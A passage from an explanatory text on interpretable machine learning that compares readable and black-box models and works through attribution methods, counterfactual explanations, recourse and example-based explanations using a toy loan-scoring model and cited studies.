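| Random forest (many trees combined) | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (each correcting earlier errors) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs almost completely removes the trade-off seen between logistic regression and boosted trees, which is larger on the second task. Lengerich and colleagues likewise found additive models about as accurate as neural networks and a popular kind of boosted trees.

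A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO produced a similar result. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. According to Rudin, black boxes had no advantage on the data, and an additive model won one of the prizes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states more generally that most methods are about equally accurate on tabular data, meaning data arranged like a spreadsheet.

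*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 16 readable methods on 216 tabular datasets. It included no black boxes, so it can't settle how readable models compare with them, but it does show that the choice of readable model matters. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, the explainable boosting machine, a modern additive method, ranked first, and plain linear models were near the bottom. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no answers, the explainable boosting machine was slightly ahead, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

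Making a model readable can take more computing time. Billa and colleagues found that a method that searches for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long as the ordinary method, but produced more compact trees that were only slightly less accurate.

For tabular data, DARPA's assumption is too general, and Rudin's third premise often holds. There are exceptions, so each team has to check its own dataset. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and measuring how much each increase in complexity improves performance. Rudin suggests that the law could require organisations that introduce black-box models to report how accurate readable alternatives are.

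### Images and language

Readable models are harder to build for photographs and text. A photograph's features are pixels, and a short rule about three pixels would be meaningless. Rudin's alternative is a neural network that compares parts of a new photograph with typical parts from its training photographs, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow, and adds up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. However, the similarities also come from a neural network, so people can see which parts it matched but can't easily tell why they count as similar.

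For language models, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) attributes the trade-off to how people design models. It requires a model's output to depend only on concepts its users understand, combined in ways they can follow, an idea related to concept bottleneck models. The paper's language models match equivalent opaque ones, which is evidence that the trade-off is not inevitable. However, most people who use language models today use large ones that were not designed this way.

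### Size, and what readers do with simple models

Lipton warns that any of these models can grow too large to read. The model that predicts returns to hospital has more than 4,000 terms, so for each patient, Caruana and colleagues sort the terms by their effect on the risk and show only the top six. A doctor can learn a lot about one patient this way, but nobody has read the whole model. Billa and colleagues limited their ordinary trees to six levels of questions to keep them readable.

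Even eight features can be too many for people to understand a model by reading its weights. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and the researchers either showed its weights or hid them. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind people who saw no weights.

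The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. Seeing the simple model's weights also didn't lead people to follow its good predictions more closely.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd apartment. When they added a note that its layout was unusual, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. People who could see the weights also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where everyone estimated the prices before seeing the model. A lender could likewise flag unusual applications and ask loan officers for their own view before showing them the score.

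The best format also depends on the data. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict the outputs of small neural networks using either weights or a decision tree that approximated the networks. Weights helped more on the wine-quality data, where the features had roughly linear effects, and trees helped more on the mushroom data, where they didn't. People predicted less accurately when they used the tree from memory than when they could see it, so a loan officer applying a set of rules should probably have them on the screen.

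## Explanations that score the inputs

A loan officer can understand a model by reading its weights only if there are few of them and each has a clear meaning. For large neural networks, developers often use *attribution methods* instead. These methods give each input feature a score for a single prediction, called an attribution, which is meant to reflect how much the feature contributed to the output.

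A share has several reasonable definitions, and they give different scores even for the lender's formula. The examples below all use the applicant with a steady job, high debt and a missed payment, who scored 30.

### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest method sets one feature to a reference value, leaves the others alone and records the difference:

effect of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its reference value)

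Here f is the model and x is the input. The reference values together form the *baseline*. Suppose the baseline is 0,0,0, which represents an applicant with no steady job, no high debt and no missed payment, and that this applicant scores 60. Without the job, our applicant's score would fall from 30 to 10, so the job's effect is +20. Removing either the debt or the missed payment would raise the score from 30 to 70, so each has an effect of −40.

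Each number is the exact effect of changing one fact. An applicant deciding whether to pay off the debt needs to know the −40. But the three effects sum to −60, while the applicant's score is 30 points below the baseline's. The method double-counts the extra 30-point deduction for having both problems, because fixing either one removes it.

The method can also miss causes, just as the list of deciding facts in the refusal letter could be empty. If either problem alone were enough for a refusal, the method would assign each an effect of zero.

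### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It fits a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour around one input:

1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of a photograph.
2. Create variants of the input by switching off random parts, for example by greying out patches.
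3. Run the black box on every variant.
4. Give more weight to variants that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few of the parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

The sum runs over the variants z. D is the distance between a variant and the original, σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and Ω penalises complicated explanations.

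The loan example has only eight variants, so sampling is unnecessary. Weighting all eight equally gives the additive fit from the last section, with +20 for the job and −25 for each problem. If only the applicant and the three variants that differ from the applicant in one fact count, each problem gets −40. If every changed fact halves a variant's weight, each problem gets −30.

All three results are correct. The −25 is the average effect of high debt over all eight applicants, and the −40 is its effect for someone in this applicant's position. A reader who sees only the coefficients can't tell which of these the developer chose.

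Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable models that used at most ten features for any one input, so they knew which features mattered. LIME found more than 90% of those features on average. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that a linear explanation may be unfaithful if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. Switching image patches on and off, they add, can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the sepia tone isn't in any one patch. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting the linear model involves several sources of uncertainty, which a plain list of coefficients doesn't show.

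### Shapley values and SHAP

In the 1950s the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Attribution methods treat the features as the players. Switching the features from their baseline values to the applicant's, one at a time, shows how much each switch changes the score. A feature's *Shapley value* is the average change in the score from switching that feature, taken over all possible orders.

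The job adds 20 points in every order. High debt subtracts 10 if it comes before the missed payment and 40 if it comes after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so high debt averages −25, and the missed payment also gets −25. The three values sum to −30, the gap between the two scores.

For n features, the general formula is

φi = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't contain feature i. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features have the applicant's values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

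*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method based on this formula. SHAP replaces the single baseline with an average, so v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 52.5. The applicant's job then gets +10 and each problem gets −16.25. These add up to −22.5, the difference between the average and the applicant's score of 30.

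Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make LIME's regression produce Shapley values. The fit must match the model exactly at the baseline and at the input. Every other variant, with k of the M features switched on, gets the weight

(M − 1) / [(M choose k) × k × (M − k)]

In the loan example, each of the six other variants has a weight of 1/3. This version is called Kernel SHAP.

An exact calculation needs every subset of the features. Three features have eight subsets, but 30 have more than a billion. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the problem is NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows a fast exact method for all models. Tools therefore usually estimate the values from a sample or use shortcuts for particular types of model.

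### Gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

A *gradient* measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Neural networks are trained with gradients, so the software to compute them already exists. In the lender's formula, the gradient for high debt is −10 − 30c. That is −40 for our applicant, the same as the effect of removing the debt.

Gradients fail to show an input's contribution where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x alone raised the output.

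Their solution, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies it by the change in the feature:

IGi = (xi − x′i) × ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα, with α running from 0 to 1

Halfway along the line from 0,0,0, the applicant has half a missed payment. No real application could include that, but the formula still gives it a score. At a fraction α of the way, the gradient for high debt is −10 − 30α, and its average over the whole line is −25. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps along the line are usually enough to approximate the average.

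The result here equals the Shapley value, but the two methods can differ. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the first feature, while the Shapley method gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

For images, a common choice is *Grad-CAM*. Many image networks have layers that produce *feature maps*, grids of numbers that record where in the picture a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the maps A1, A2 and so on from the last of these layers. It weights each map by w, the average gradient of the score for a class such as "dog" with respect to that map:

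heat map = max(0, w1A1 + w2A2 + …)

The result is a coarse picture of the regions that raised the score for "dog".

### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose the lender compares the applicant with somebody who has no steady job and no high debt but has missed a payment. That baseline, (0, 0, 1), scores 50. The Shapley values become +20 for the job, −40 for the debt and 0 for the missed payment. The missed payment gets 0 because both people have one, even though the applicant's score would be 40 points higher without it.

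| Method | Job | Debt | Missed payment | Sum | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature | +20 | −40 | −40 | −60 | The effect of changing one fact about this applicant |
| LIME, nearest neighbours only | +20 | −40 | −40 | −60 | A linear approximation close to this applicant |
| LIME, all eight inputs equal | +20 | −25 | −25 | −30 | The average effect of each fact over all applicants |
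| Shapley values, baseline 0,0,0 | +20 | −25 | −25 | −30 | Shares of the gap to an applicant with none of the three |
| Shapley values, baseline 0,0,1 | +20 | −40 | 0 | −20 | Shares of the gap to an applicant with only a missed payment |
| Shapley values, average applicant | +10 | −16.25 | −16.25 | −22.5 | Shares of the gap to the average score |

The baseline resembles Miller's foil, the alternative in a "why" question. An applicant who asks "Why did I score less than my neighbour?" has chosen the neighbour as the foil. Problems arise when a tool sets the baseline without telling the user.

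For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture as the baseline, because it contains no objects and the network's score for it is close to zero. But integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so black pixels always get 0, even if the model recognises a black cat by its colour. For loans, it isn't clear who would count as a neutral applicant.

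The scores also depend on which output the developer explains. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, then against the baseline 0,0,0 the job gets 0 and each problem gets −1/2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a checklist for reporting these choices, including the exact output, the units that receive scores and what it means for a feature to be absent.

### What the Shapley axioms guarantee

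Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP with three properties:

1. *Local accuracy*: the attributions and the starting value add up to the model's output.
2. *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the input gets 0.
3. *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its attribution doesn't fall.

They prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have all three. This result applies only once somebody has chosen v(S). The values for the baselines 0,0,0 and 0,0,1 both satisfy the axioms, so the axioms don't determine whether the missed payment should get a score of −25 or 0.

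Sundararajan and colleagues similarly argued that integrated gradients was the only method with the required properties, but other researchers later found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the argument with four different sets of axioms.

Correlated features make the choice of v(S) harder. Suppose the score is 100 − 30b − 30c, the alternative from the last section, and half of all applicants have a steady job and no high debt, while the other half have high debt and no steady job. Someone who learns only that an applicant has no steady job can infer the high debt, so the expected score falls by 15 points. Averaged over the possible orders, the lack of a steady job and the high debt each get −7.5, although the formula never uses employment.

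The alternative is to ignore the correlation and vary each feature independently. The job then gets 0 and the debt gets −15, but the calculation includes applicants with both a steady job and high debt, and no such applicants exist. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the first way, then suggest assuming independence to simplify the estimate, which leads to the second. A regulator looking for proxies might want the first version, while a developer checking what the formula uses would want the second.

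Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that fixing such problems requires additional methods, such as causal reasoning. They also doubt that Shapley values suit the purposes people want explanations for. The loan example supports the first point, because calculations on the formula alone cannot determine whether unemployment led to the debt.

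### Randomisation checks

If an attribution depends on what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using heat maps that highlight the pixels or regions behind a network's prediction. In the first test, they replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working backwards, and compared the maps before and after.

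Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers they randomised.

When the researchers began randomising blocks of layers, the signs of the integrated gradients scores changed almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomised. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so its scores show the input's shape even when the gradients are random.

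In the second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised these labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model, produces pictures much like some of these maps.

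*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results depend on the images and the task. Its experiments used pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and a separate network trained to identify each. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label and passed this modified check.

The reply shows that a method can fail on one task and do well on another. When a picture contains a single object, a map of what the network used may look like an outline of the object, so the original tests were hard to pass. But a developer who gets the same map from a trained and a randomised network still can't use it to debug the trained one. Adebayo and colleagues present their tests as a way to rule methods out, so passing them doesn't prove that a method is faithful either.

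### When methods disagree

Many practitioners run several attribution methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most considered methods to disagree if they chose different top features, ranked them differently or gave them different signs.

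Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole regions and agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of only 0.001.

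In a second study, 25 participants saw pairs of explanations for a prediction that a defendant was at high risk of reoffending. When the explanations disagreed, about a third of the reasons participants gave for choosing one concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. Another third concerned how well the explanation fitted the participant's intuition, which is a test of plausibility. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work, and only two of them proposed resolving them by measuring something such as faithfulness.

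Some of this disagreement is harmless. The −40 and the −25 for high debt are both right, because −40 is the effect of removing it and −25 is its share of a gap. Krishna and colleagues found a similar split among the gradient methods. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the product of gradient and input, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Practitioners could avoid some conflicts by deciding what they want to know before they choose a method.

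*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that attribution methods agree about them, with a setting that controls how much they agree. This may spare practitioners some confusion, but the methods can agree and all be wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP and several other methods with the effects of directly changing features inside a language model. Agreement among the methods did not predict whether they matched those effects.

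### Impossibility theorems

Applicants often want to know what would happen if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large class of methods can be no better than guessing when used to predict this. The theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, and linear means that features that don't interact get the scores they would get on their own.

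To see why, suppose two lenders score applicants on income alone. Both give 20 points to someone with no income and 50 to someone who earns £30,000. The first lender's score keeps rising with income, while the second's peaks at £25,000 and is falling by £30,000. With no income as the baseline, a complete method must give income +30 in both cases, because income accounts for the whole 30-point difference. The applicant can't tell from the +30 whether earning a little more would raise or lower their score.

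The theorem extends this to models with many features. Whatever a model does near an input, another model can do the same there but behave differently elsewhere, so that the feature gets any attribution one likes. Suppose somebody uses attributions to test whether the output falls as a feature rises. Let the *sensitivity* be the chance that the test detects a fall when there is one, and the *specificity* the chance that it raises no false alarm when there is none, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

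specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, with 0.5 for both, does equally well.

The proof requires features that can take a range of values, a baseline that isn't confined to the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and a class of models flexible enough to fit nonlinear functions, such as ordinary neural networks. It doesn't cover linear models or the lender's three yes-or-no features. Plain gradients remain reliable for sufficiently small changes.

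The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions on trained networks, using ten networks for each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could reveal which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images.

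Another defence is that SHAP divides up the gap between a model's prediction and its average prediction, and was never meant to predict the effect of changing an input. This correctly describes the mathematics, but people do use SHAP for such predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of patient survival.

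They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times with altered inputs. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model responds to small changes in ten features. The check detects more than 90% of the models that do and gives no false positives, provided the output can't change too steeply.

Feature rankings are also limited when features are strongly correlated. If high debt and missed payments nearly always occur together, a model may rely mainly on one after one training run and on the other after the next, with almost the same accuracy. Both versions belong to the Rashomon set. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that in such cases no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and decisive about every pair of features. A lender that wants a faithful and stable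 ranking has to report the two features as tied.

### Zero for the only feature that matters

*Explainability is Not a Game*, by Marques-Silva and Huang, criticises SHAP using models small enough to calculate its scores exactly. One model predicts how many extracurricular activities a college student will do. It always predicts 1 for honours students, whatever their home or subject. Yet for an honours student from a city who studies science, SHAP gives honours status a score of 0, the urban home about 0.08 and the subject −0.5.

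Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, work through an even smaller case:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the input being explained, both features are 1. Whenever feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 regardless of feature 2. The average output over all four rows is 0.75. Learning feature 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. Learning it second lowers the expected output from 1.25, the average of the two rows where feature 2 is 1, to 1. These two changes cancel, so feature 1 gets a score of 0. Learning feature 2 changes the expected output by 0.5 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so feature 2 gets the average, 0.25.

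Defenders of SHAP can reply that its scores measure something other than this notion of relevance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this defence and argues that no interpretation of the scores would stop them from misleading people. It also quotes an early justification of Shapley values, according to which a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of 0.

The defence is stronger than this answer suggests, because feature 2 does influence the model. When feature 1 is 0, feature 2 determines whether the output is 1.5 or −0.5, and SHAP includes those outputs in the average it uses for comparison. Feature 2's score of 0.25 is therefore a correct share of the gap between that average, 0.75, and the prediction, 1. But the critics are right that anyone who reads the scores as a ranking of what determined this prediction will get the order backwards.

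The critics have since turned to repairing the scores. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to the choice of v(S). Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but base v(S) on logic. For example, v(S) can be 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 then gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. For the lender's refusal, the debt and the missed payment get 1/2 each and the job gets 0, which matches the correct refusal letter. However, the paper finds that the corrected scores are at least as hard to compute as the originals.

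### Uses that hold up

Attributions are well justified when someone wants to divide a numerical difference among the inputs and states the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues mention insurance premiums calculated from credit features. A customer who pays £90 more than a stated reference customer may reasonably want a breakdown that adds up to £90, but nobody should present it as advice on how to lower the premium.

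Attributions can also suggest where to look for a problem. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw LIME highlight the snow, and 3 trusted it afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes attributions as helpful for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but insufficient on their own for explaining a model's internal computation.

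Such a clue still needs checking, because a highlighted patch of snow may only be conspicuous. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attributions depend on how salient a feature is, not on how informative it is for the task. A developer can test the clue by editing the snow out of the photograph and running the model again. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* found that attributions located inserted emotional wording in a text far more often than chance, but failed to locate deletions. They may therefore be of little help when an output is caused by something missing from the input.

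Some attribution problems become easier when features that act together share a score. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and that attributions to groups can succeed. In the loan example, the applicant's two problems get −50 as a group and the job gets +20, for a total of −30. Resolving both problems would raise the applicant's score by the same 50 points, from 30 to 80.

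## Explanations by counterfactual, example and concept

A *counterfactual explanation* states how the input would have had to differ for the output to be different, as in "If you hadn't had high debt, you would have got the loan." From this, the refused applicant can learn that paying off the debt would have been enough, which an attribution of −25 for high debt doesn't show.

### Searching for the closest counterfactual

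Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving counterfactual explanations to people affected by automated decisions. Each explanation gives the values of the facts that led to the model's score, and other values that would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the changes are as small as possible. People don't need to understand the model to use the explanation.

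To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the trained model f fixed and looks for a new input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The program solves this for one value of λ, then keeps raising λ and solving again until the output is close enough to y′.

For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

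d(x, x′) = Σ |xk − x′k| / MADk

MADk, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical person is from the median on feature k. Dividing by it puts income and age on comparable scales. Adding up absolute differences rather than squared ones favours counterfactuals that change only a few features. Yes-or-no features need another measure because if, for example, most applicants have never missed a payment, the MAD for missed payments is 0 and the formula divides by zero.

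The loan example has two equally close counterfactuals, which can be found without a search. The score would rise to 70 if the applicant cleared the debt or had no missed payment, and each of these changes only one fact.

The search for a counterfactual can return impossible values. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, with race recorded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. Some counterfactuals gave a student a race of 0.3 or −0.4. When the researchers allowed only 0 and 1, the counterfactuals for Black students always changed their race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that left race unchanged would not have shown that the predictions were independent of race, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on.

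The smallest change that makes a network relabel a photograph is often too slight for people to see. The altered picture is useless as an explanation, so a counterfactual has to be realistic as well as close to the original. Some programs favour counterfactuals that resemble typical cases of the desired class. Liedeker and colleagues used one of these programs on three datasets, and it found a valid counterfactual for only 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in the obesity data and 25 of 60 heart patients.

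### Which one to give

A lender may reject an application that it would have approved if the applicant had owed less, or if their record had shown no missed payment last year. An applicant who wants to reapply soon needs the counterfactual about debt, because they may be able to pay it off but can't undo a missed payment. Someone who never missed a payment needs the other counterfactual, because it shows that a clerical error led to the rejection. The lender can't tell which applicant it is writing to, so it should give both. Wachter and colleagues also recommend offering several different counterfactuals.

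A credit model with hundreds of features has more counterfactuals than fit in a letter to an applicant, so the lender must choose which to include. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that this choice gives the lender power over the applicant, which it could use in its own interest. Even a well-meaning lender must either guess what is best for the applicant or collect more private information to find out. The lender could avoid choosing by disclosing many counterfactuals, but that would eventually reveal the model.

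Most programs pick the closest counterfactual. To see whether people agree with that choice, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, showed 20 people pairs of ways to turn a refused loan application into a successful one. The study deliberately used pairs in which plain closeness favoured one option and a measure weighted by difficulty favoured the other. Participants chose the closer option in 64% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

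The participants also disagreed about what was difficult. One would rather have moved to a government job than asked for a smaller loan. In a second study, with 41 people, a model predicted each person's choices with 84% accuracy using their sense of difficulty and the largest change they would accept. A lender could therefore do better by asking applicants what they are able to change.

### Recourse

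*Recourse* is advice a person can act on to get a better decision. A true counterfactual can fail as recourse because it changes one input and keeps the others fixed. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a lender that approves a loan when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. One counterfactual is that the applicant would get the loan with a salary of $100,000 and the same savings.

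Counterfactual advice can recommend more change than necessary if it ignores how one feature affects another. Suppose applicants are approved when their salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a $75,000 salary and $25,000 in savings would need a salary of $100,000 if their savings stayed fixed. But if they save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 would add $3,000 to their savings and be enough for approval (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000). The advice can also recommend too little change. A model of rice yields might favour a higher field, all else being equal, but higher fields are colder, so moving uphill may not raise the predicted yield at all.

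Karimi and colleagues would instead search for the *action* that takes the least effort. For each candidate action, a program works out the effects on all the features and then runs the model on the result. This requires knowing how the features affect each other. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations for those effects, so a lender without them can only offer advice that will probably work.

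US lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons, and many choose these with attribution methods such as SHAP. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, show how this can leave people with "reasons without recourse". For one person refused by a credit model, the four features with the largest SHAP scores were all ones that the person couldn't change or that wouldn't have changed the decision. Two other features would have worked. Cheon and colleagues propose scoring each feature by

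responsiveness = possible changes to the feature that lead to approval / all possible changes to it

For our applicant, high debt scores 1 and the steady job scores 0. The missed payment also scores 0 because it can't be changed. If every feature scores 0, the person either can't get the loan or has to change several things at once.

When a decision is based on rules, reversing it may often take several changes. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, describes a family that applies for public housing but has too many assets and already owns a home. Under US rules, either one disqualifies the family. A language model correctly explained that the assets were over the limit, but if the family spent them down and reapplied, the agency would refuse it again because of the home.

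Arunkumar V encoded seven sets of rules for public benefits and computer access and checked every possible case, rather than a sample of real applicants. In six of the sets, when a refusal had two or more reasons, acting on any single correct reason almost never reversed it. Twenty language models explained a sample of these refusals. The strongest models cited enough facts to reverse the decision in 92% to 99% of cases, and the smallest in 23% to 70%. Checking whether the stated reasons were true did not identify the bad explanations, but instructing models to list every rule that applied improved most of them.

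Even complete advice assumes that the model will be the same when the applicant returns. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, point out that the model can change because people follow the advice. An employer's model might favour programmers who are active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If rejected candidates install a tool that fakes activity, the retrained model will learn to ignore GitHub, and the candidates will have wasted their effort. In a simulation based on college admissions data, retraining cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice by nearly 80%. The simulation made superficial changes easier than real improvements, so this result is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Acceptance didn't fall when the advice was to improve something that causes good grades.

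### What people learn from counterfactuals

Miller's work on contrastive questions suggests that people should find counterfactuals natural, but the experimental results are mixed. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with an AI's help. Each received either no explanation, attribution scores, a single counterfactual house, or a counterfactual with a range of values for each feature. Only the people given ranges estimated prices significantly better than those given no explanation. However, the differences between the kinds of explanation were not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that ranges are better than single values. None of the explanations helped participants when they later had to guess the AI's predictions for new houses.

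Participants in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) understood counterfactuals less well than feature-based explanations. According to the studies that *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) summarises, people generally see counterfactuals as easier to act on, but a counterfactual that doesn't fit their needs may be worse than a list of features. A counterfactual shows precisely what would have changed a decision, but there is less evidence that it helps people predict how the model will treat the next case.

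### Typical cases and similar cases

A program can also explain a prediction by showing other cases. A *prototype* is a typical member of a class, such as a mushroom that closely resembles most of the poisonous ones. A *nearest case* is a past case that resembles the one being explained. A program can find it by using the trained model to measure similarity, as Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) note in *Explaining Explanations in AI*.

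In the loan example, three kinds of past applicant each differ from the current applicant in one fact. The lender refused those without a steady job, who scored 10, and approved the other two kinds, who scored 70. If similarity means having a similar score, the nearest case is an applicant who scored 10. This shows the officer that the lender has refused someone similar, but not why it refused either of them. The two kinds of approved applicant would be more informative, and they are real examples of the two counterfactuals described earlier.

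Explanations by example rely on people recognising the similarities that the model uses. In 2022 Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested whether people do this with the part-matching networks that Rudin favours for photographs. People's ratings of the matches often differed from the network's, and people found many explanations convincing even when the prediction was wrong.

### X-rays chosen to teach radiologists

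*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a DARPA-funded system that selects examples as a teacher would. The system explained the decisions of a neural network that examined chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. For each new X-ray, the system looked for four training images: one where the network had correctly found a collapsed lung, one where it had correctly found none, and one of each kind of mistake.

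The choice of the four images depended on a simulated student, a copy of the AI whose final decision step had only those four images to learn from. The system tried 10,000 random sets and selected one from which the student became almost certain to give the AI's answer for the new X-ray. In symbols,

P(examples | AI's answer) ∝ P(student gives AI's answer | examples) × P(examples)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the last term is a prior preference for certain kinds of set.

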